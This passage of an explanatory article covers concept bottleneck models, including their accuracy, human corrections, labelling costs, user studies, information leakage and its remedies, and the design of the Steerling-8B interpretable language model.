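- Sequential: the computer trains *g* first and then trains *f* on *g*'s predictions, so *f* can adapt to the usual mistakes.
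- Joint: the computer trains both at once, and looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible over all the training examples:

error in the answer + *λ* × (sum of the errors in the terms)

The number *λ* (lambda) sets how much the terms matter compared with the answer. Suppose one version of a network has an answer error of 0.20 and a total term error of 3.0, while another has an answer error of 0.25 and a total term error of 1.0. With *λ* = 1, the totals are 3.20 and 1.25, so training favours the second version, which has the better terms. With *λ* = 0.01, they are 0.23 and 0.26, so training favours the first. When *λ* is zero, the term errors don't count and the result is an ordinary network. As *λ* grows very large, joint training approaches the sequential method.

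### How accurate the models were

The knee X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American project that follows people with knee arthritis or at high risk of it. The researchers used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where each observation was one knee at one visit. The task was to predict a standard severity grade, which ran from 0 to 3 in their version. The ten terms described narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone) in particular parts of the knee.

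The other task was to identify the bird in each of 11,788 photographs as one of 200 species. Its terms were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as particular wing colours and beak shapes.

| Model | X-rays: typical error, in grades | Birds: wrong species |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

"Typical error" is the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight. The bottleneck did not increase the error on X-rays and may even have reduced it. On birds, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. One likely reason for the difference is that radiologists use these same knee features to assign the grade, so the list covers nearly everything relevant, whereas 112 attributes may not capture everything that separates 200 bird species.

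The models predicted the terms fairly accurately. The bird models got about 3% of attributes wrong, but most birds lack most attributes, so a model that always answered "absent" would have been wrong only about 10% of the time.

The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network on X-rays, but there was no comparable saving on birds. The bottleneck did help with birds when the researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50%, presumably because birds on many different backgrounds share an attribute such as a black wing.

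### Correcting one X-ray

Suppose *f* adds up four terms, each scored from 0 (absent) to 3 (severe). The numbers are invented, and the real *f* for X-rays was a small three-layer network whose arithmetic is harder to follow.

| Term | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint space narrowing | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Bone spurs on the thigh bone | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Bone spurs on the shin bone | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
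| Sclerosis | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 1.9 |

The total rounds to grade 2. A radiologist decides from the image that the "spurs" on the thigh bone are an artefact of the X-ray. She overwrites the 3 with a 0 (an intervention), and *f* produces a new total of 1.0, or grade 1. She can now say that the model would have given a lower grade if it had not detected spurs on the thigh bone.

Her statement is about the model, not the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could improve the model's grade, but reducing the actual swelling would not change the arthritis, so a patient would be wrong to read the explanation as medical advice.

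The intervention also tests only the second stage. It shows how *f* used the value for spurs, but not why *g* mistook an artefact for a spur, and *g* is as opaque as any other image network.

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by copying the recorded term values from the dataset into the model. On X-rays, correcting two of the ten terms cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model did best, as expected, because its *f* had learned from recorded values. On birds, they had to correct several groups of attributes before accuracy rose much. They acknowledge that even this result overstates the benefit, because the "true" attributes were the usual ones for the species, so every correction used information about the correct answer.

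Corrections worked less well in two of their variations. A joint X-ray model with *λ* = 0.01 instead of 1 got slightly worse after corrections, because its units no longer matched their terms well enough. Corrections also helped less when they replaced the three-layer *f* with a plain weighted sum like the one in the table, and they could not say why. This second result is awkward because a weighted sum is the easiest kind of *f* to read and most later work uses one.

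### When a correct correction does harm

Suppose the radiologists' agreed grade for the invented knee was 2 after all. The model had also underrated the narrowing, which should have been 3, and its two mistakes had cancelled out. If the radiologist corrects only the spurs, the result is 1.0, so an accurate correction changes a correct grade to a wrong one. Correcting the narrowing as well gives 1.8, which rounds to 2 again.

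Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, study this problem in models that also have an unnamed channel from the image to the answer. They find more of it when the list of terms is incomplete. Training a model to do well once someone has corrected every term doesn't reliably prevent it, and few users will check every term on a list of hundreds. As a remedy, they penalise the model during training whenever an additional correction increases its error.

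Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, tried that penalty on 80 sets of bird attributes. In all 80, harm from corrections fell but the error after corrections rose, and almost all of that rise was present before anyone had made a correction. Corrections can do less harm when the initial prediction is already worse. In all 21 comparisons of two other training methods on breast ultrasound images, the method that reduced harm reduced the benefit from corrections even more. A low harm score may therefore just mean that the model barely responds to corrections. Logging its prediction before and after each correction would show whether this is the case.

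Mistakes can cancel each other out, so someone investigating a past decision has a reason to test terms in combination, as with heart rate and age in the triage example. Changing only the spurs would correctly show that they affected the grade, but it would not show that the model had reached the right grade through two errors.

### Who supplies the examples

The knee labels took a lot of expert time. Two radiologists graded each X-ray, and a third settled the more serious disagreements. Two readers also assessed joint space narrowing, but only one assessed each of the other terms. The researchers used these labels as the "true" values for both training and simulated corrections, so the "true" value of a bone spur is usually one person's opinion.

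Some of the values are assumptions. The project assessed terms other than narrowing only for participants who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, the researchers entered zero for those terms, assuming the features were absent. They also dropped eight of the original 18 terms, including cysts, because each feature was missing from at least 95% of the training images, which left the network too few examples to learn from. A lawyer or patient may later ask about one of these rare features.

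The bird labels were cheaper and noisier. Each came from a single crowdworker who was not a birdwatcher, and people disagreed over whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. This removes a lot of random error but also gives some photographs false labels, since males, females and young birds of one species can look different and the wings may be out of sight.

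Lai and colleagues took more care in labelling their ultrasound images. Two readers with eight and nine years' experience independently labelled six groups of features, and a reader with sixteen years' experience settled every disagreement. The first two readers were not given the diagnosis. This matters because someone who knows that a lump is malignant may be quicker to call its edge irregular.

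Few hospitals can afford this for thousands of images. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) tested what happens when experts label the terms for only some patients, using breast masses and calcifications on mammograms and nodules on lung scans. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random case with a feature gets a higher score than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

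When 0% to 20% of patients had term labels, a standard bottleneck model for breast masses averaged 0.819 for the diagnosis but only 0.585 for the terms. It diagnosed well even though the terms it relied on were little better than guesses. An explanation built from those terms would have been close to worthless, and diagnostic accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

Ma and Gilhuijs improved the prediction of terms by using how often each feature generally occurs in benign and malignant cases. For patients without term labels, training pushes the average predictions towards these frequencies. The frequencies are also used to set the starting weights of *f*, and this step had the larger effect. With term labels for 10% of patients, the AUC for terms reached 0.741 for masses (up from 0.619), 0.787 for calcifications (up from 0.650) and 0.642 for lung nodules (up from 0.597). Diagnostic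 accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network.

The 10% figure overstates the saving, because the best frequencies came from the training patients' labels, which someone had already produced. Frequencies based on general radiological knowledge gave lower term accuracy for masses and calcifications and about the same accuracy for nodules.

### Terms and labels from other AI models

Developers can also use a language model to propose the terms and a vision-language model, trained on large numbers of images with text, to label the training images. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) publish their GPT-4 prompts in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*. They asked for "the most important features for recognizing something as a" given class, such as a breed of dog, and for "the things most commonly seen around" it. They then removed terms that were longer than 30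 characters, too similar to the name of the class, or only weakly present in the images.

The second instruction can produce terms that describe a photograph's background instead of the bird. Water is commonly seen around ducks, for example, but a network that identifies ducks by water will fail to recognize them on dry land. The term would still be readable and the explanation faithful.

CLIP, a model from 2021, is a common tool for labelling. It converts an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they match. Another tool, Grounding DINO, looks for the feature that a phrase describes and draws a box around it. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found that such labels can differ considerably from human ones, even when experts write the list of terms. In earlier work, some automatically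 proposed terms were irrelevant or not visible in an image, but still affected decisions. The networks often gave correct answers based on poor terms.

The same group then tried a compromise in *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026). They took expert labels for 340 images and used a statistical model to extend them to other images that a vision model represented similarly. The table gives the F1 score for the terms, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and false detections. The ranges cover three automatic methods and two versions of the compromise.

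| Images | Automatic labels only | 340 expert-labelled images | Expert labels for all training images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 0.48–0.79 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.86 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.65 |
| Faces | 0.54–0.58 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.77 |

A few hundred careful labels helped a lot, and on birds and skin lesions they worked about as well as labelling everything. The results on faces show again that the accuracy of the final answer is a poor guide to the accuracy of the terms. One automatic method scored 0.99 at telling men from women, higher than the fully labelled model's 0.96, but its terms scored 0.58 compared with the fully labelled model's 0.77.

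Automatic labelling did worst on medical images. In Ma and Gilhuijs's tests, specialised vision-language models scored about 0.50 on tumour features, which is no better than guessing. The labelling models in these studies are small and several years old, so stronger ones may well do better. A developer would still need expert labels to check their accuracy.

More terms don't solve the problem either. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) extracted 376,194 findings from radiology reports, used them to describe CT scans, and predicted 221 conditions from those descriptions. (The system doesn't reserve one unit per term, so it only resembles a bottleneck model.) One phrase about calcified arteries was the top-ranked finding for 20 conditions, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Arteries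 calcify with age, so the phrase may have been a proxy for the patient's age. For 86 conditions, the researchers restricted the system to findings that clinicians had approved as relevant evidence. This didn't reduce accuracy, as the average AUC was 0.751, compared with 0.741 before.

That is probably the best argument in this group of studies for readable terms. The doctors could see that the system was using bad evidence and could remove it, but they needed to know what good evidence would look like.

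### Do terms help people make decisions?

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies. In the first, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right.

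The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four levels of support: none; the model's answer; its answer with six terms, each marked as detected or not; or the same display with terms they could switch on and off to see whether the answer changed. Each participant with support saw eight right answers from the model and two wrong ones.

| Support | Emails: people's accuracy | Birds: people's accuracy |
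| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and terms | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable terms | 83% | 83% |

With emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the differences between the three were too small to rule out chance. Terms did help with the emails that the model got wrong. People who could see the terms but not edit them were right on 68% of these emails, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. Editing the terms brought no measurable benefit. Participants were right on 82% of the emails where they changed a term and 83% of those where they didn't.

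The bird study was more favourable. Only the two groups that saw terms did reliably better than people without support. Participants mostly edited terms that the model had got wrong, changing 33% of these and 5% of the terms it had got right. They identified 88% of birds correctly when they edited at least one term, and 79% when they edited none.

However, in both studies, about a third of the participants who could edit the terms never did. Excluding them raises accuracy in the bird study's editing group to 86%, which is significantly higher than with the model's answer alone, but only barely (p = 0.049). The people who chose to edit may simply have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that motivation can't fully explain the result, because excluding non-editors made no such difference in the email study.

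They conclude that terms help most when the task is hard for the user, the terms are easy to recognise, and the user works with them. It is easier to agree on whether a bird has a striped chest than on whether an email has an "operational tone". Two of the researchers independently labelled the study items and agreed on 90% of the bird terms and 74% of the email terms.

Seeing the terms can also mislead people. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, mistaken terms seemed to make people more likely to reject the model's correct answers, but not when they could edit the display. In both studies, people who did edit were slightly less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice, the only one of eight trust questions on which their trust fell. This was reasonable, given how often the terms were wrong.

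The gains are modest. Participants, who were members of the public choosing between two options, scored 83% with editable terms, while the model alone would have scored 80%. The studies suggest that clear, editable terms can help non-experts as they make decisions in an unfamiliar task.

These studies provide less evidence about explaining a decision afterwards. The participants had the bird in front of them and wanted to identify it. An investigator wants to know why the system gave a particular answer months ago, and may need to predict what it would have done in a slightly different case. Nobody in these studies had to do either. Inaccurate terms are also a bigger problem for an investigator. The email model classified 92% of its test emails correctly, but detected only 7% of the emails that asked the reader to open an attachment. Its record for such an email would nearly always read "attachment: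 not detected". That would correctly show what the model had used, but would mislead anyone who relied on the record to learn what was in the email.

### What to keep from each decision

A concept bottleneck model computes a value for every term, but it doesn't keep those values unless its designers arrange for that. A useful decision record would hold:

- The original image and the exact steps that prepared it. Koh and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 512 by 512 pixels and rescaled its brightness before the network received it.
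- The raw value of every term. Bogani and colleagues warned participants that the same set of detected terms could lead to different answers, because the strength of each detection counted too. A list of ticks would not be enough to reproduce the decision.
- The scale of those values. In the X-ray model each term was relative to its average and spread in the training data, so a stored value of 1.2 means nothing without those two figures.
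- The answer, the time, and the versions of both *g* and *f*, since a developer may retrain one without the other.
- Every edit: who changed which term, from what value to what value, and the answer before and after. Otherwise nobody can later tell the model's mistakes from the user's.
- Any information that reached the answer by a route other than the terms, if the model has such a route.

The term list, the error rate for each term, and the definitions used to label the examples need storing only once per version. The definitions are needed because a term's displayed name may not match what its detector learned. In the sparrow study, the detector trained on labels for "brown crown" appeared on participants' screens as "crested head", with a definition that mentioned a tuft of feathers. The labelling rules should also distinguish "absent" from "nobody checked", since a zero in the knee data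 could mean either.

The term values for an X-ray are just ten numbers, so they take up almost no space. With those and a working copy of *f*, a tester can change any term and recompute the grade without the image, which also protects the patient's privacy. The result can still be misleading if there is leakage, which is extra information that a value carries beyond its term. The ten numbers aren't enough to answer a question about a cyst. For that, the tester will need the image, examples of cysts to train a new detector, and a working copy of *g* to find out whether the cyst changed any of the ten values.

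## Tests of whether a learned term carries more than its name says

A cyst can change the score a network gives "bone spur", even if cysts are not on the list of terms. A score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than a yes or no, and training tends to add whatever helps predict the answer. Because of this leakage, a decision record can contain the right term with the right yes or no and still mislead the reader.

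### A spur score that depends on a cyst

Suppose a hospital's network looks at knee X-rays and decides whether to refer patients to a surgeon. Its only term is "bone spur", and a score above 0.5 means "present". The surgeons want to see patients with cysts, which in this invented hospital occur only in knees that also have spurs. After training, the network behaves like this:

| Knee | Patients | Score for "bone spur" | Decision |
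| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spur and cyst | 100 | 0.9 | Refer |
| Spur, no cyst | 100 | 0.6 | Don't refer |
| Neither | 200 | 0.1 | Don't refer |

The second stage refers anyone who scores above 0.75, and its referrals are perfect. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so an audit would find that the network detects spurs perfectly.

A year later, a patient with a spur score of 0.6 asks why she got no referral when a man with a score of 0.9 did. An investigator with only the records would probably say that her spur was harder to see. But both spurs were equally clear, and the scores differed because he also had a cyst. Counterfactual tests don't help much. Changing his 0.9 to 0 cancels the referral, which makes the spur look decisive. Changing her 0.6 to 1 only confirms a spur the network had already found, yet it produces a referral that no surgeon would want.

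Changing the score without crossing 0.5 is more revealing. If lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 flips the decision, the decision must depend on something besides whether a spur is present. That could still be uncertainty about the spur, since a blurry one might also score 0.6. To rule this out, the tester has to check whether the scores still predict cysts or referrals among patients who definitely have spurs.

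### Measuring leakage in bits

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

*I*(*A*; *B*) = uncertainty about *B* − average uncertainty about *B* once *A* is known

The hospital refers one patient in four, so there are 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether a given patient is referred. Half the patients have no spur and are never referred, while those with a spur are referred half the time. Knowing whether a patient really has a spur therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so the true term supplies 0.31 bits. The network's score is enough to predict every referral, so it supplies all 0.81 bits, and the extra 0.5 bits are leakage.

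Write *C*ᵢ for the true value of term *i*, *Ĉ*ᵢ for the value the network predicts, and *Y* for the right answer. The extra information can concern the answer or another term:

- Task leakage: *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*). The predicted value reveals more about the answer than the true value does.
- Leakage between terms: *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ). The predicted value of one term reveals more about another term than its true value does.

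Both definitions use the true value as a baseline because terms can be legitimately related. Spurs and cysts tend to occur together in this hospital, so any good spur detector will provide some information about cysts.

These quantities can be hard to estimate in real networks, especially when a model represents each term by a long list of numbers. Most experiments therefore look for simpler signs, such as a model that is more accurate than its terms should allow.

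### Which parts of the image matter

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) examined the same X-ray and bird tasks as Koh and colleagues, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. With both joint and independent training, the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. The researchers warned that saliency methods may not suit these models, so the maps are weak evidence on their own.

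Their other test is more convincing. They trained X-ray models that had only one of the ten terms and compared them with a model that received the true value of that term. If nothing else got through the bottleneck, the true value should be about as good as it gets. These are the typical errors, in grades of arthritis, for the tenth term and for the full list:

| Model | Tenth term only | All ten terms |
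| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model did almost as well with a single term as with ten. That term's score had evidently become an estimate of the grade. The same thing happened when each of the other terms was used alone, and when *λ* was set to 1, which gives the terms substantial weight in training.

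Leakage also distorts estimates of which factors mattered most. On the bird data, Margeloiu and colleagues compared each term's contribution in the trained models with its contribution in a model that used true values. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the sequential model scored 0.47 and the joint model 0.24. They concluded that independent training might be the only one of the three methods that works as intended.

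### Irrelevant terms and missing terms

Leakage also occurs when training doesn't reward the first stage for helping with the answer, as joint training does. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using the terms "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true value of both terms was therefore "no" for every image, so a model that relied only on them would have to guess and would be right 50% of the time.

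The first stage was trained on the terms alone, before any training on the odd-or-even task. The second stage then used the first stage's scores to tell odd from even and got 69% right. The scores differed slightly from image to image, and the differences followed the shapes of the digits. The score for "is a 4" tracked the main way the shapes vary, and that one dimension is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

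Even meaningless terms can help a model predict the outcome. For each term, the researchers divided the space of possible images at random and labelled everything on one side "yes". With 100 of these terms, a model reached 92% on the odd-or-even task using scores and 78% using only yes/no values, so a long enough list of yes/no answers can also pass on much unintended information. An investigator therefore can't assume that a term is related to the outcome just because its score predicts the outcome well.

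In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues left out a term that the answer depended on. They generated three independent yes/no properties, and the right answer was "yes" if at least two were present. The model had terms for only two of them. Those two agree half the time, and then they determine the answer. When they disagree, the answer depends on the missing property, and a model using only those terms has to guess, so its best possible accuracy is 75%. Jointly trained models got more than 90%. The model's score for each term predicted the missing property with an AUC of about 0.75, although the property was unrelated to either term and a score that reflected only its own term would have given 0.5.

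Giving the model a spare, unlabelled unit for the missing property did not fix this. The spare unit only sometimes learned the property, and the named units still carried information about each other.

### Feeding a model its own answers

A newer test is simple enough to run on almost any model of this kind. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of two types of cartoon robot, distinguished by physical features such as foot shape. Because they wrote the rule that assigned the types, they knew which terms mattered and their true values.

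Correcting the uncertain terms raised a standard bottleneck model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0% when the model had the right terms and accurate labels. When CLIP had supplied the training labels, the same corrections lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Wrong labels could explain part of such a drop, so the researchers also rounded each of the model's own scores to yes or no and used the rounded scores in place of the originals. Rounding doesn't change whether the model predicts that a term applies, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model must have been relying on the exact scores. Corrections also lowered accuracy on two real datasets.

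An investigator can apply this test to a single stored decision, but a pass is only weak evidence that the term carries no more than its name says. In the knee example, rounding 0.6 up to 1 changes the woman's result, which reveals the extra information in her score. Rounding 0.9 up to 1 leaves the man's referral unchanged, although his score carries just as much extra information as hers.

### Yes/no values

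If the trouble comes from the room inside a score, the obvious remedy is to pass on only a yes or a no. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), measured what that costs. These are their results on birds:

| What the second stage receives | All 112 terms right | Species right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
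| Scores, joint training, *λ* = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Scores, joint training, *λ* = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes/no values | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes/no values, terms predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The third row is the clearest case of leakage in the table. The model named the right species for 82% of the photographs but got the full list of terms right for only one in a thousand, so nearly all of its explanations would have contained at least one false statement.

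The model in the last row has a more elaborate first stage, which predicts each term partly from the terms it has already predicted. After predicting fur, for example, it is less likely to predict scales too. This almost eliminated the gap in accuracy but took roughly five times as much training time. The comparison somewhat favors yes/no values, because the models that used them had a two-layer network as their second stage, while the others had a plain weighted sum.

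By November 2026, the accuracy lost by replacing scores with yes/no values had shrunk further. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared the two on four datasets. Switching to yes/no values lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, and on one artificial dataset it appeared to help slightly. Park's own yes/no model groups images by typical combinations of terms, such as black wings with a black body, so correcting one term also updates the related ones. It was more accurate than the score-based model on all four datasets, with 72.4% against 67.5% on birds.

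Instead of rounding each score, these models draw many yes/no lists at random according to the predicted probabilities, run the second stage on each list, and average the results. The second stage can no longer learn a hidden cut-off between a probability of 0.6 and one of 0.9 for "bone spur". But the two probabilities still produce somewhat different averages, so the record has to hold the exact values.

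### Independent training and information penalties

With independent training, the second stage learns only from true values, so it can't learn a code hidden in the scores. On birds, this method did about 10 points worse, if we compare the first row of the table with the best jointly trained model, which reached 82.7%. The protection is incomplete because the second stage still receives scores when the system is in use.

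Another approach penalises unwanted information during training. A method called concept whitening, which Rudin helped to develop, makes the values of different terms uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues found that they could still predict each of three terms from the units assigned to the others. This is possible because uncorrelated values can still be closely dependent. For example, a number drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square. Mahinpei's group suggested penalising mutual information directly, but only for terms that are independent in reality. Bone spurs and joint narrowing are not independent, so a network forced to treat them as unrelated would get one of them wrong.

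Any remedy that works completely also limits accuracy to what the listed terms can support. In the knee example, a network that uses only spurs can be right for at most 75% of patients, while the leaky network is right for all of them. Developers can anticipate this limit with Havasi and colleagues' completeness score, which divides the information that the terms carry about the answer by the information that the terms and the image carry together. For the knees, the score is 0.31 ÷ 0.81, or 38%, from which the developers should be able to tell that an important term is missing.

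### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the field needs the leakage it has been trying to eliminate. Complete lists of terms are rare outside the laboratory because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every term that will matter. Automatically generated lists don't solve the problem, since models that use them still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks. If the list is incomplete, a model without leakage will miss something, and few people will use a diagnostic system that is readable but often wrong.

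He also disputes that leakage makes a model impossible to correct, since several leaky designs respond to corrections at least as well as independently trained models. He argues that the effect of leakage depends on whether the model has a place for the extra information. He calls leakage benign when the model keeps everything relevant that the terms miss and also keeps each term's own information in a known place, so that someone can overwrite the term without destroying the rest.

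To encourage this, he adds a third part to the total that joint training minimises:

*λ*ᵢₙₜ × (error in the answer after setting every term to its true value)

Training repeatedly replaces the score for a spur with its true value, which erases any information about a cyst encoded in that score. The network therefore performs better if it encodes that information elsewhere.

The main experiment used bird data and only 22 of the 112 terms. The leaky model had 500 unnamed units alongside the 22 named ones.

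- It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra units.
- It detected the terms equally well, with an AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.939.
- It remained more accurate as the researcher corrected terms. After several corrections it was already better than the other model was with all 22 true values.
- For each species, he listed the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, and a leaky model without the new training shared 2.0.

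He found similar effects of the new training on several other datasets. He concludes that the usual measures don't justify calling the leaky model less interpretable, and that critics who do so should state a criterion that could prove them wrong. He accepts that its explanations are partial, but says that if the list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either and makes many more mistakes.

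This is a strong argument when the goal is making decisions, because a gain of 26 points is much larger than anything the remedies above can offer when most of the terms are missing. But extra information doesn't always help. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on robots with six types of foot and tested them on robots with ten. Three of their designs could pass on information beyond the terms, but none did better than an ordinary network, even after someone had corrected every term. One had encoded the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but its second stage, trained only on familiar feet, made little use of the information in that form.

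### Explaining one decision with a leaky model

The defence is weaker for someone investigating a past decision, who needs more than good average performance. It works best for models that keep the extra information in separate units. In a test on animals with only 9 of 85 terms, Espinosa Zarlenga's training made models with one score per term more accurate than independent models at first, but the one-score models lost accuracy as he corrected terms. The corrections removed the leaked information, as in the knee example.

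In the knee example, a record with a separate unnamed unit would be better than one that points to the wrong reason. The spur score would be close to 1 for both patients, while the unnamed unit would be high for the man and low for the woman, so the investigator could see that something other than the spur explained the difference. The record still wouldn't tell the woman why she got no referral, and the unnamed unit could be responding to the make of the X-ray machine as easily as to a cyst. Espinosa Zarlenga regards such shortcuts as a legitimate concern, though one that applies to neural networks in general.

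The comparison of weights doesn't settle the question either. The most heavily weighted units are mostly the same named terms in both models, but 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. If five terms have weights of 1 and the 500 unnamed units have weights of 0.02, and every unit ranges from 0 to 1, the terms can add at most 5 to the score and the unnamed units 10. The unnamed units also often matter in practice. The two models' accuracy differs by 26 percentage points, so they must have given different answers for at least a quarter of the photographs.

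So the investigator needs to know how much the unnamed part mattered in the particular case. Havasi and colleagues built a model that lets the investigator check this. It has a side-channel of unnamed yes/no values, plus a small network that estimates what those values would typically be for a given list of terms. The investigator can run the model with the real values or the typical ones. If the answer is the same both ways, the terms are probably enough to explain it. If the answer changes, an honest explanation has to include the fact that something outside the list was decisive. A hospital could run both versions at the time of each decision, store the two answers, and look for missing terms in the cases where they differ.

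## Steerling-8B: a language model trained on 33,000 named concepts

A language model has to deal with every subject people write about, so it needs many more terms than the ten that may be enough to grade a knee. In 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named terms built into it. Like Havasi and colleagues' design, it has a place for information that its terms leave out. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they made the list of terms, trained the model and measured the results. They call the terms concepts.

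### Where the list came from

The team found no usable list of that size, so it derived one from text.

1. It sampled 6.6 million documents (web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers) and cut them into 44 million passages. Most were about 150 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of one.
2. A language model from the company Mistral gave each passage 10 to 15 tags for its subject, purpose and tone. A passage about a fishing trip in a Pokémon episode got "anime", "storytelling" and "lure-use", among others. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
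3. A program grouped the distinct tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. The team threw out about 17,000 clusters whose tags didn't belong together.
4. The Mistral model wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Merging near-duplicates left over 33,000 concepts.
5. The team trained a smaller model, the annotator, to predict which concepts a passage contains. It then labelled 11 billion passages, well over a trillion tokens.

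The list includes about 80 labels for tone and 38 for references to demographic groups, which the team drew up separately. So Steerling did get examples of some sensitive terms, but only examples of texts that mention a group.

Steerling was trained to treat the annotator's labels as true, but they are rough. The same Mistral model that had written the tags and the names rated the labels on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the passage). It gave them an average of 2.94, compared with 3.62 for the original tags. People who rated small samples from the earlier stages scored them about 0.4 points higher than the model did. The annotator also assigns only a limited number of concepts per passage, and Steerling's training counts every other concept as absent, so, as with the zeros in the knee data, a concept marked absent may never have been checked.

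### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can write a plausible name for almost any pile of words, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that are unusually common in its passages:

lift of a word = its frequency in the concept's passages ÷ its frequency in all passages

If "sonata" is one word in a thousand in passages about classical music and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100.

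Nine people saw only these words, wrote their own name for each list, and rated how clearly the words formed a concept. Across 303 responses, they judged the words a recognisable concept in 55%, borderline in 27%, and incoherent or noisy in 17%.

In a second round, eight people rated how well names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The Mistral model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names of different but similar concepts scored 2.72 or less, so the raters weren't approving everything.

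This is decent evidence that the naming method works. But 34 concepts are only about a thousandth of the total, and people in the first round found a fair number of the word lists hard to understand. If that holds for all the concepts, several thousand have the same problem. The study also compares names with words from the labelled passages, so it can't show whether Steerling's own value for a concept matches the name.

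### How one word gets its score

Most language models write from left to right. Steerling starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them one at a time, beginning with the one it can predict most confidently. For each blank:

1. Thirty-two layers turn the surrounding text into 4,096 numbers, the internal state *h*.
2. Two small networks read *h* and give every concept a score between 0 and 1. One handles the 33,732 named concepts. The other handles 101,196 "discovered" concepts, which have no labels and which the model developed during training.
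3. Each concept has a fixed direction, also 4,096 numbers long. The model multiplies each direction by the concept's score and adds up the results. It uses only the 32 highest-scoring named concepts and the top 128 discovered ones.
4. Whatever part of *h* the concepts don't reproduce is the remainder, *ε*.
5. The model adds up the three parts and multiplies the sum by a set of weights for each token in its vocabulary. That gives every token an output score, and a higher score makes the token more likely.

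The last step is only multiplication and addition, so each output score splits exactly into contributions:

score of word *y* = Σ *k*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ · *W*ᵧ) + Σ *u*ⱼ(*U*ⱼ · *W*ᵧ) + *ε* · *W*ᵧ

Here *k*ᵢ and *K*ᵢ are the score and direction of a named concept, *u*ⱼ and *U*ⱼ are the score and direction of a discovered concept, and *W*ᵧ are the weights for the word. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

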